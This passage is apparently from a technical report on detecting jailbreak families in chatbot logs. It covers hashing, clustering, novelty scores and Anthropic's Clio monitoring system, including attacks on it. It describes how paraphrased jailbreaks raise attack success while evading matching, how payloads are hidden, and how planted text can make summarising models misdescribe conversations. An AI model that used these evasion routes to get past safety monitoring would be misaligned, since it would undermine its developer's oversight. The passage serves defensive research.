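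A technique called MinHash shortens each comparison. It puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of a prompt's shingles comes first. Two prompts have the same first shingle with probability $J$, because each shingle in $A \cup B$ is equally likely to come first, and the prompts match exactly when that shingle is also in $A \cap B$. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers. The share of numbers on which two signatures agree estimates $J$.

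Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, and two prompts become candidates for a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a particular band with probability $J^r$ and fail to agree on any band with probability $(1-J^r)^b$, so they become candidates with probability

$$1-(1-J^r)^b.$$

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
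|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

With 20 bands of 5, the program is almost certain to match two copies of the 300-word scene, but has only a 35% chance of matching two copies of the 30-word one. Wider bands produce fewer false candidates but miss more real matches. False candidates do little harm, because the program can compute the similarity of each candidate pair and discard the poor matches. A missed pair matters less in a large family, because two copies that don't match each other can both match a third.

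The signatures take up little space. By Leskovec's figures, 100,000 of them need 40 megabytes, so a day's 10 million would need about 4 gigabytes. The developer could also use them as the fingerprints suggested earlier, to compare templates across customers whose text it can't read. A customer might object that the signatures reveal when two firms have sent nearly the same document.

### How a paraphrase breaks the match

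Changing a word changes every shingle that contains it. With five-word shingles, changing one word in ten changes half of the shingles if the changed words are evenly spaced. The original and the paraphrase then share a third of their combined shingles, and the program will probably miss the match. If someone changes every fifth word, the two prompts share no shingles.

Small changes can also help a prompt get past a safeguard. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested jailbreaks from public forums on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of the prompts now worked less than 10% of the time, which suggested that OpenAI had added a new safeguard. The researchers then altered some words in the most effective prompts. The table lists their success rates alongside the similarity that evenly spaced changes would produce.

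| Words changed | Jaccard similarity | Chance of matching the original | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.90 | nearly 100% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 80% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 8% | 86% |

Their changes may not have been evenly spaced, so the middle columns are only a guide. But the versions that worked best would also have been the hardest to connect to the original.

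A paraphrase that many people copy still forms its own family, because the copies match one another. The developer then has two families that it doesn't know are related. Near-exact matching fails completely only when the wording differs with every user or every attempt.

### Jailbreak families on public forums

Shen and colleagues also took an early census of jailbreak families. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. When three people checked 400 prompts, they almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

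The team measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn one prompt into another. They linked prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then used the Louvain algorithm to group prompts with many links among themselves into 131 families.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones appeared on seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread and adapt the templates that work, and that the rest soon disappear.

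Most new families will therefore be small and short-lived, and a developer who waits for one to grow will filter out many failures. But some families may be small because their users want them to be. Prompts from one family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and the team found people on Discord asking others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection.

These figures are based on posts, whereas a developer would count uses in its logs. In WildChat, 45 users sent one template a total of 274 times. A family with only two published versions could have been used thousands of times or not at all.

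### Why embeddings group by subject

A developer can group prompts that share a technique but not their wording by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, needs the number of clusters in advance. It picks that many centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its prompts, and repeats until little changes. Every prompt ends up in a cluster, even one that resembles nothing else. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN form clusters where many prompts lie close together and leave the rest ungrouped as noise.

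Both depend on what the embedding treats as similar. Prompts in one jailbreak family can ask about different subjects, so ordinary clustering may separate them. For example, two prompts might use the innkeeper scene, one to ask about malware and the other about poison, while two more ask the same questions plainly. A developer looking for jailbreaks wants the two innkeeper prompts grouped together, but an embedding trained to represent meaning may instead put the malware prompts in one cluster and the poison prompts in another.

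*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) gives some evidence of this from an embedding-based detector. In role-play jailbreaks, the words of the harmful request affected the detector's score more than the text around them. However, this may be because the detector was trained to recognise harmful prompts, which a clustering program is not.

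Clusters can also mix jailbreaks with innocent prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped the embeddings of their collection, most jailbreaks lay near ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character. In live traffic, the innkeeper family could easily land in the same cluster as prompts from real playwrights.

### Removing the payload

An obvious remedy is to remove the payload before computing the embedding, using the same kind of automatic extraction as Active Monitoring. The embedding would then represent only the innkeeper scene, so the question about malware couldn't move it closer to other malware questions.

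Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, tested how well this works on prompt injections, a related attack in which planted text overrides a model's intended instructions. They labelled 4,663 attack templates by technique, removed the payloads, and clustered the templates without using the labels. They also instructed one embedding model, F2LLM, to represent how a text is constructed instead of what it asks for.

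Their main measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 when the clusters match the technique labels no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

| Embedding model | k-means | HDBSCAN | Left ungrouped by HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.26 | 0.01 | 81% |
| F2LLM | 0.36 | 0.14 | 70% |
| F2LLM with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 7% |

The instruction clearly improved k-means clustering, but removing the payload without adding the instruction was not enough. Sorting the templates by source dataset scored 0.40, higher than either model without the instruction. HDBSCAN did badly throughout. With the instruction, it left few templates ungrouped, but only because it put nearly all of them into two clusters.

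Even the best result depends heavily on one dataset. Around 2,000 of the templates came from it, and they wrap the same 400 tool names in different ways. Without that dataset, F2LLM with the instruction scored 0.37, and sorting by source scored 0.32.

Two templates that used the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same dataset. If they came from different datasets, they did so only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The clusters still depended more on each dataset's wording than on the technique. If two online communities wrote their own versions of the innkeeper trick, a developer using this method would probably sort them into two families.

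Splitting one jailbreak family into several clusters is a fairly minor mistake, because it only means that someone investigates the same technique more than once. Merging a new technique into an old family is worse, because the new technique may then go uninvestigated. A developer searching for new jailbreaks should therefore prefer clusters that are too small to clusters that are too large.

### Describing the technique first

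Another remedy is to have a language model describe each prompt's technique in plain words, and then cluster the descriptions. "The user asks the model to answer as a fictional character" fits both the innkeeper prompt and the ship's doctor prompt, even if they share no shingles.

Researchers from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions tried this on real conversations in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). They took single-message conversations from WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and selected those where OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They then tested each prompt on a model with little safety training and kept the about 16,850 that got a harmful answer.

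The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then asked GPT-4 to extract the plain request from every prompt and identify the tactics around it, including any that weren't on the list. GPT-4 quoted the relevant passage for each tactic, explained why the tactic applied, and defined any new ones. The team clustered the definitions rather than the names because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names.

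GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, an average of more than six per prompt. Clustering reduced these to 5,688 distinct tactics, compared with 510 when the same process was applied to 666 jailbreaks from public forums. Real conversations therefore seem to contain far more variety than the published lists, although the team also examined about 25 times as many prompts from conversations as from forums.

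The total of 5,688 probably overstates the number of different ideas. The team found 2,526 tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat, which implies that only about 740 appeared in both. Two groups of chatbot users this large should have more in common. It is more likely that many clusters are slightly different descriptions of the same trick and that a looser similarity threshold would have merged them.

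A jailbreak family can also combine several tactics. The innkeeper scene might use a fictional setting, a character who knows everything and a demand to stay in role, which would put it in three clusters. A developer could recover the family by grouping prompts by their combination of tactics. This would also help the developer notice new combinations of old tactics, which may work even if the model resists each tactic separately.

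Asking a language model to describe every conversation would be expensive, so the method suits prompts that have already passed some filter. It can also miss new techniques, because if GPT-4 doesn't detect what is unusual about a prompt, it may describe the prompt using a tactic from the list, and the prompt will then be grouped into an old cluster.

### Judging whether a family is new

Once a family exists, the developer can measure its distance from the families it already knows. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of a prompt $x$ and $k_1, \dots, k_n$ are known jailbreaks, one simple score is

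$$\text{novelty}(x) = 1 - \max_i \cos\bigl(e(x), e(k_i)\bigr),$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For a family, the developer can average the scores of its members.

*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a visual search tool built around this comparison. It places conversations on a map beside 666 known jailbreaks and colours each region by how often the model's answers were flagged. It also shows how similar each message in a conversation is to the nearest known jailbreak and highlights any shared text.

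In one trial, a safety researcher used the tool to examine 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. The researcher noticed a region, separate from the known jailbreaks, where 25 of 28 conversations had flagged answers. Many of the prompts there began the same way and shared no long passages with the known jailbreaks, so the researcher classed them as a new kind of jailbreak. An internet search then showed that another paper had already described it.

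A novelty score can therefore only show that a jailbreak is missing from the developer's own list. All nine experts who tried the tool found jailbreaks with it, and eight said it made them easy to identify. But Jin and colleagues didn't compare it with a simpler method or count the jailbreaks the experts missed. They also warn that it may slow down above 10 million data points, which is one day's traffic in the running example.

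A developer would learn more from measuring both distance in wording and distance in technique than from either alone. Combined with the share of harmful answers, the two distances roughly separate the three kinds of novelty described at the start.

| Nearest known wording | Nearest known technique | Harmful answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Steady | A known jailbreak |
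| Far | Close | Any | A new wording of a known technique |
| Far | Far | Some | A new technique |
| Close | Close | Rising after a model release | An old jailbreak that has begun to work |

The date when a family first appeared can support this judgement. A developer can compare the first use in its logs with the first post on public forums. If the use in the logs came first, the template may have begun as somebody's private discovery. Public dates can be late, though. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracks jailbreaks shared in online communities, found 42.9% of them first on Discord, where many groups are invitation-only. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days must separately record the date each family first appeared.

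Developers can use growth to decide which families to examine first. Counting accounts is usually better than counting conversations, because one person can send the same template hundreds of times. If the innkeeper scene goes from two accounts to forty in a week, someone has probably published it. If one account sends it forty times, the account's owner may still be refining the prompt, and the AI developer has a chance to respond before it spreads.

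But ordinary software also sends the same wording repeatedly with different content. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations and found large jumps in conversations and users after September 2024. Removing conversations that followed a template cut these jumps by more than half. A translation app that pastes each customer's text under a fixed instruction would look like a fast-growing family with many users, so growth and the number of accounts would not distinguish it from a jailbreak.

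### How wide a family should be

Researchers don't agree on where one family ends and the next begins. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 existing ways of classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks and found that no two divided the attack techniques the same way.

Broad families are easy to agree on but of little use for finding new jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted attack conversations from an organised testing exercise into seven families. One family, covering impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 696 conversations (51%). The innkeeper scene would belong in it, as would almost any new technique that used a story.

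If every small variation becomes its own family, reviewers get nearly as many reports as they would without grouping. A developer could use both narrow families to detect changes and broad ones to decide which specialist should review each change.

Linking prompts in pairs can also merge families by accident. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, a simple program groups all three even when A and C have nothing in common. A single message that combines two popular templates could join their families this way. Community detection, which Shen and colleagues used, reduces this risk because one link between two dense groups usually isn't enough to merge them.

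### One-off prompts and machine-varied wording

A jailbreak used only once has no family, so density-based clustering leaves it as noise, while k-means assigns it to the nearest cluster. Searching for unusually complex prompts won't reliably find it either, since Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations. They conclude that users' strategies have stayed much the same over time, but a new technique could be as simple as an old one.

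Software that rewrites a jailbreak for every attempt can make one attacker's prompts look like many one-off prompts, but how well this works depends on the software. *WildTeaming at Scale* also describes a tool that combines the mined tactics into new attacks, and compares the variety of its attacks with that of two earlier tools, AutoDAN and PAIR. On one open model, AutoDAN's successful attacks had an average embedding similarity of 0.97, even though they made different requests, so a clustering program would group them easily. The attacks from PAIR and the new tool, which both use language models to write fluent prompts, had an average similarity of only 0.53.

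Describing the technique first should help here, because the new tool's successful attacks on that model used only 55 distinct tactics. However, the tool built those attacks from tactics the researchers had already catalogued, and an attacker's software could use tactics that no one has catalogued.

Attackers can also make payloads harder to remove by hiding them. In a prompt injection competition that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, people who could observe a defence relied far more on hiding the payload. If the program misses a hidden payload, the embedding may reflect the disguise or the subject instead of the technique.

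### Grouping prompts that nobody flagged

All three early studies began with conversations or posts already marked in some way, mostly by users' tags in Shen and colleagues' study and by moderation flags in the other two. Clustering therefore couldn't find jailbreaks that these tags and flags had missed.

A developer could instead group all of its traffic, flagged or not. Locality-sensitive hashing makes this practical for near-identical prompts. Starting from one flagged conversation, the developer could then find every other use of its template, including those that the model refused or the filters didn't flag.

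The harmless templates would vastly outnumber the jailbreaks, so the developer would need to rank the groups, for example by how often the model's answers are flagged. Suppose the answer check wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. A group of forty harmless conversations would then have 0.4 flags on average. If six of the forty innkeeper conversations are flagged, chance is very unlikely to be the reason.

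The group might still be harmless, as when a forum company uses one template to have forty abusive posts summarised. But the developer would need to investigate that template only once, and could then set aside every later conversation that used it unless the model's answers began to change.

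## Summarising and clustering usage without reading every conversation

Matching prompts by wording shows a developer that forty people sent the same text, but someone still has to read the text to learn what it was for. Across millions of conversations, that means a lot of reading, mostly about other people's private affairs. Anthropic instead has a language model summarise each conversation, groups the summaries, and shows analysts only a description of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, whose name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

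The team designed Clio to find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses of the model that nobody had thought to look for. These include new jailbreaks but also, for example, a sudden rise in requests to interpret dreams, and most of what Clio finds is harmless.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

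Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code can compute some, such as the number of messages. For others, a small language model (Claude 3 Haiku in the published version) reads the conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. One standard question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" For the innkeeper conversation, the answer might be that the user wanted a role-play in which an innkeeper explains how to break into a computer.

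Next, Clio computes an embedding of each answer and groups the embeddings with k-means. The number of clusters grows with the sample and can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the exact numbers, because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity is too little to form its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It gets 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so it can describe what sets the cluster apart. The same model builds a hierarchy by proposing broader categories, removing duplicates, assigning each cluster to the category that fits best, and renaming the categories to match their contents. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse.

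Analysts explore the result as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map to show other facets, such as which clusters are growing or how often the safety classifiers flagged each one.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the small model to read them. At that rate, summarising all 10 million daily conversations in the running example would cost about $4,900 a day. A large developer could afford this, so computing cost is not the main obstacle to finding jailbreaks this way.

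### Four layers of privacy protection

In an ordinary run, Clio has four protections against revealing who said what:

1. The prompt for the first summary tells the model to leave out private information, including all proper nouns.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes the clusters gets another instruction to leave out private information.
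4. A model acting as an auditor rates each cluster description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

The auditor scores text from 1, if it identifies a person, to 5, if it has no identifying details. The lowest acceptable score is 3, for details that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

To test these protections, the team ran the auditor at successive stages on a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, this fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

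The last result is reassuring but rests on far fewer items than the first two. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the team's cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions to check. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 6%. The result also depends on the auditor, which was 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions. The team made the test examples with leaks by inserting invented private details into real descriptions, so the test may be a poor measure of how well the auditor catches subtler leaks.

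### What the accuracy tests measured

The team also checked whether the summaries and clusters were accurate. Reviewers compared summaries with real conversations, and cluster names with the clusters' contents. To test the whole process, the team had Claude write transcripts on known topics in 15 languages and measured how often Clio put them in the right broad category.

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
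|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster name is accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Higher-level name is accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic transcript is in the right category | 94% | 84% |

The 94% comes from 19,476 transcripts in 20 categories, where random guessing would score 5%. Tamkin and colleagues think part of the drop to 84% happened because Claude was evasive about harmful subjects, which made both the summaries and the synthetic transcripts worse. Some of the concerning categories also overlapped.

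These results are good evidence that Clio can show what people talk about, but weaker evidence that it can find a jailbreak. Each category in the main test held about 1,000 transcripts, or 5% of the total, while the innkeeper scene accounts for forty conversations in 10 million. The categories were also all topics, such as financial planning, so the test didn't measure whether Clio can group conversations by how the user phrased the request.

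### Safety runs use different rules

Anthropic's public help page on Clio promises that, in research into general usage, employees have no access to raw conversations and Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops two of the four protections, the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

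In a safety run, Clio keeps clusters that come from only a few accounts, and members of a small team with access can open the conversations in them. Descriptions of Clio often leave this out, but a search for jailbreaks would hardly work otherwise. Suppose one person sent the innkeeper scene forty times and the forty conversations formed their own cluster. An ordinary run would delete the cluster for having too few accounts. Even if the cluster survived, analysts would have only a two-sentence description and couldn't read the template.

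Safety runs can also include some API traffic, but they leave out trusted customers with zero-retention agreements. The published statistics came only from consumer chat.

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which safety runs led Anthropic to remove accounts. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together. In another, a few accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude.

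The third case is closest to a jailbreak. Clio grouped sexually explicit role-play from many accounts into one large cluster, and all of it used the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were coordinated, and says it generally wouldn't have removed an account for a single explicit conversation. The paper doesn't say whether the structure was new to Anthropic, whether it was designed to get past safeguards, or whether the company retrained its classifiers on it. The case shows that Clio can bring a shared template to a reviewer's attention, at least when many accounts use it for the same purpose.

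The accounts' shared purpose probably helped, because Clio might have put them in different clusters if they had asked for different things. Matching by wording doesn't have this weakness, but the team says simple text matching would have missed the formats used in several of its cases.

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects people to use its models in ways it hasn't foreseen. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and it then clustered a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. It did the same with political conversations before that year's US elections. Most of the accounts it removed for election-related misuse had been used to produce ordinary campaign material, which its rules forbid.

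### Comparing classifier flags with a concern score

Clio's most useful contribution to finding missed jailbreaks may be its comparison of two judgements of the same conversations. The team took a random sample of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). The team then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

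Across clusters, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. Where they differ, at least one is probably wrong. A cluster with many flags and low concern suggests false positives. The team found several, including conversations in which people were improving their CVs, programmers were asking about networks, and Dungeons & Dragons players were discussing how much damage a sword does.

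A cluster with high concern and few flags may contain harmful conversations that the classifiers missed. The team found that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained fictional role-play with sensitive themes. The innkeeper scene could easily belong in the second cluster.

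A developer who learns that its classifiers miss most conversations in one cluster can search that cluster next for jailbreaks, and can re-test its prompts or collect new training examples from it. An unflagged conversation isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, since the model may have refused or another safeguard may have stopped it.

The comparison treats the concern score as the truth, although a language model assigns it. To justify this, Tamkin and colleagues had people score 200 conversations on the same scale, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores. However, half of those conversations were chosen at random, and the safety tools had already flagged the other half. Few if any can have been harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed, which are the ones the comparison is supposed to find.

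The model that scores the conversation may also have the same weakness as the model that answered. If the innkeeper scene leads Claude to believe it is writing a play, it may also lead Claude to score the transcript as a harmless play. But the scoring model has the advantages of seeing the finished answer and not being asked to continue the scene.

Averaging causes another problem. Suppose the forty innkeeper conversations fall into a cluster with 960 harmless role-plays. If each of the forty scores 5 and every other conversation scores 1, the cluster's average is

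$$\frac{40 \times 5 + 960 \times 1}{1000} = 1.16.$$

To make it easier to read, the team's published chart leaves out clusters with an average below 1.75. This cluster would reach that average only if the innkeeper scene made up almost 19% of it. A developer looking for jailbreaks would do better to compare the scores conversation by conversation, pick out those with high concern and no flag, and cluster only those. This would separate the innkeeper scene from the harmless plays.

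### How a question about topic hides the technique

Clio's clusters depend on the question used to summarise each conversation. The answer to "What is the user's overall request?" is the payload, so the clusters have the same problem as ordinary embeddings, which group prompts by subject. The forty innkeeper conversations would be scattered among others about breaking into computers or, if the model summarised the scene as ordinary playwriting, among conversations with real playwrights.

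The privacy instructions make this worse, because a two-sentence summary without proper nouns is likely to leave out the unusual phrase or invented character name that identifies a template.

Tamkin and colleagues note that analysts can change the question, for example to "What is the user's prompting style?" Such a question could put the innkeeper and the ship's doctor in the same cluster, much as clustering by described technique does. They don't report testing it, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topic.

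Questions that assume a problem exists can also give misleading results, according to the appendix, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. If a developer asked which trick each user had tried, a student who wrote "please explain it simply" might be grouped with users trying to manipulate the model. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. For jailbreaks, the developer could first ask whether the user seems to be getting round a restriction, and ask how only when the answer is yes.

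Even then, the first question would filter out any conversation whose technique the model doesn't recognise as a trick. A developer would also need to run the second question on some of the conversations that the first filtered out, and many of the answers would be useless.

Some jailbreak techniques appear in the clusters even when nobody is looking for them. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies on about 250,000 conversations each. Some of the clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic withheld that information from the researchers, but says it routinely passes clusters that show rule violations to its Safeguards team (Anthropic, 2026).

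In each study, Anthropic edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed. This suggests that research unrelated to jailbreaks can produce a few leads. The percentages aren't jailbreak rates, because Anthropic was also checking for privacy and quality problems, and a cluster may describe failed attempts. The leads are only short descriptions, so the Safeguards team would presumably need a safety run to find the conversations behind them.

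### Rare, hidden and absent behaviour

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In the running example, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably miss the innkeeper scene, and a sample of a million would contain it four times on average. Four conversations in a cluster of 100 would barely affect the cluster's description. K-means also assigns every conversation to a cluster, so an analyst gets no separate group of unusual conversations to review.

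Clio also can't determine what a user intends, because it has only the text and a person may spread a harmful project over several requests or several companies' models. The text also doesn't show whether the user did anything with the answer.

A jailbreak may exist even if no cluster looks suspicious. The summary may omit the relevant part of a long conversation, and Clio assigns each conversation to one cluster even if it covers several subjects. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several subjects as of May 2026. If the innkeeper appears midway through an afternoon of help with a real play, the summary may mention only the play. In the team's manual check, when the model left something out, it usually kept the more harmful requests, but it can do so only if it identifies them as harmful.

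A cluster's size is also a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, so an apparent rise in fictional role-play may only reflect where Clio drew the boundaries. The descriptions tend to exaggerate because the prompt for naming broader categories favours those that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting and treating open-ended clusters as qualitative evidence. Some exaggeration is acceptable when looking for jailbreaks, since a reviewer can dismiss a false lead in a few minutes, while a bland description could hide the template for months.

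For these reasons, the team treats clusters as leads and doesn't automatically punish accounts because of one. In safety runs, a reviewer can open the conversations to check whether the description was right, but this isn't possible in ordinary runs. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch when nobody could read the conversations.

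### Urania and formal privacy guarantees

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, which nobody can guarantee. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a Google Research system that produces similar summaries with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Since Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code, they also built a simplified copy, SIMPLE-CLIO, for comparison. The copy summarises, embeds and clusters conversations and describes the clusters, but leaves out extra facets such as the concern score.

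Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A system $M$ has $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

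When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the output is almost equally likely whether or not your conversation was in the data, so nobody can learn much about you from it.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise at three points and keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the summaries:

- It computes the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
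- It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small.
- For the remaining clusters, a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent.

Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. If the three noisy steps have privacy parameters $\varepsilon_c$, $\varepsilon_{\text{size}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}$, the whole system has $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_{\text{size}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hist}}$. This holds whatever the language models output, because each model can affect only one conversation's keywords or works only with data that is already noisy.

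The same guarantee limits what a jailbreak hunter can learn, because the published summaries must look almost the same whether or not someone used a template once. The limit is looser for larger groups. If we ignore $\delta$, applying the inequality once for each of forty conversations gives a factor of $e^{40\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 1.1, but forty can change it by a factor of up to about 55, so a popular template can still appear in the summaries.

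In practice, the keyword list is probably a greater obstacle. Liu and colleagues aim for about 200 keywords, and the private methods for choosing them keep only words that come up in many conversations. A new technique is unlikely to have its own keyword, so the innkeeper conversations would get keywords such as "role-play" and "computer security". The noise can also create false leads, since an empty cluster may pass the size check and receive random keywords.

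The guarantee covers only the published summaries. A developer could publish statistics from a system like Urania and still search the original conversations for jailbreaks under strict access rules. Anthropic similarly separates its ordinary runs from its safety runs.

### Attacks on the summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) strengthened the case for formal guarantees in *CLIOPATRA* by attacking a local copy of Clio. (Kairouz is also an author of *Urania*.) They added invented medical conversations to real ones from WildChat and tried to discover each patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted further conversations designed to join the patient's cluster and make the model reveal the disease in its description of the cluster.

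When the copy used Claude models, the attack identified the disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A more cautious version guessed only when the description contained a clear answer. It guessed for 17% of patients and was right every time.

Larger samples gave better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked on 26% of patients in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. Clio normally runs on samples at least that large, so the attack would probably rarely succeed.

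The researchers gave the privacy auditor 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a patient's disease, taken from copies of Clio built on four families of models. It flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half the top score. Its stated reasons were that age and gender were common details and that the descriptions contained no names. The danger came from combining details that were harmless separately, which helps explain how the auditor could miss every leak here despite scoring 98% in Anthropic's test. *CanaryBench* (2026) is another stress test for leaks in cluster descriptions.

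Urania did better. Even with a very weak privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 25$, the cautious attack on the Claude version was right only 48% of the time, because the noise sometimes inserted an unrelated disease. But Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania's summaries lose a lot of useful detail and topic coverage. Its privacy guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who has many conversations gets less protection.

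Anthropic disputes that such an attack is practical. It hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to examine the clusters from its 2026 pilot, and after two weeks they had not identified any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. It thinks planting conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an attacker wouldn't know when the sampling would happen or what questions the study would cover, and few of the planted conversations would end up in the sample.

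Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design in advance, and that criminals already send Claude huge numbers of automated conversations. The audit doesn't settle this, because the specialists worked only from finished clusters and didn't plant any conversations. Anthropic is probably right that a random outsider would struggle, but its argument is weaker when the person has inside knowledge of a study.

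This weakness also affects the search for jailbreaks, because if text in a conversation can make the summarising model reveal something, it can probably make the model hide something too. In one version of the attack, the planted text made the final description look like an ordinary request about writing a paper. Someone could similarly try to have a jailbreak summarised as a harmless request, such as one for a recipe. Anthropic told the researchers that it was looking at better filtering of sensitive details, but that wouldn't prevent someone from hiding a jailbreak. A developer can reduce the risk by also using methods that don't depend on a model's summary, such as matching the original wording.

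### What other developers have described

Annamalai and colleagues compare systems like Clio that other large developers have built. Microsoft used one to study health questions put to its assistant, Copilot. The system removes identifying details, summarises the conversations, and has a language model group them and name the groups. Google's ATLAS, which maps how people use Gemini in the economy, also removes personal details before summarising, though it is unclear whether the summaries are free text or fixed labels.

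OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT differs more. After a filter removes personal details, five classifiers label each conversation from fixed lists, the longest of which has 333 labels. OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels are better for counting, because they mean the same thing every month, and they give an attacker less room to extract private text. But they can't reveal a kind of use that isn't on the list. The innkeeper conversations would count as fiction or computer help, and the totals would give no sign that they shared a template.

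All three systems were built to study how people use chatbots, so we can't learn much from them about how these companies look for jailbreaks. The companies may well have internal versions with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does. Of the four developers, Anthropic has published the most detail about using such a system for safety. Its account dates from 2024, and most of the examples involve spam, explicit content and resold access. Anthropic hasn't published a case in which Clio found a new jailbreak technique before any other method did.

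## Signals that appear only across many requests

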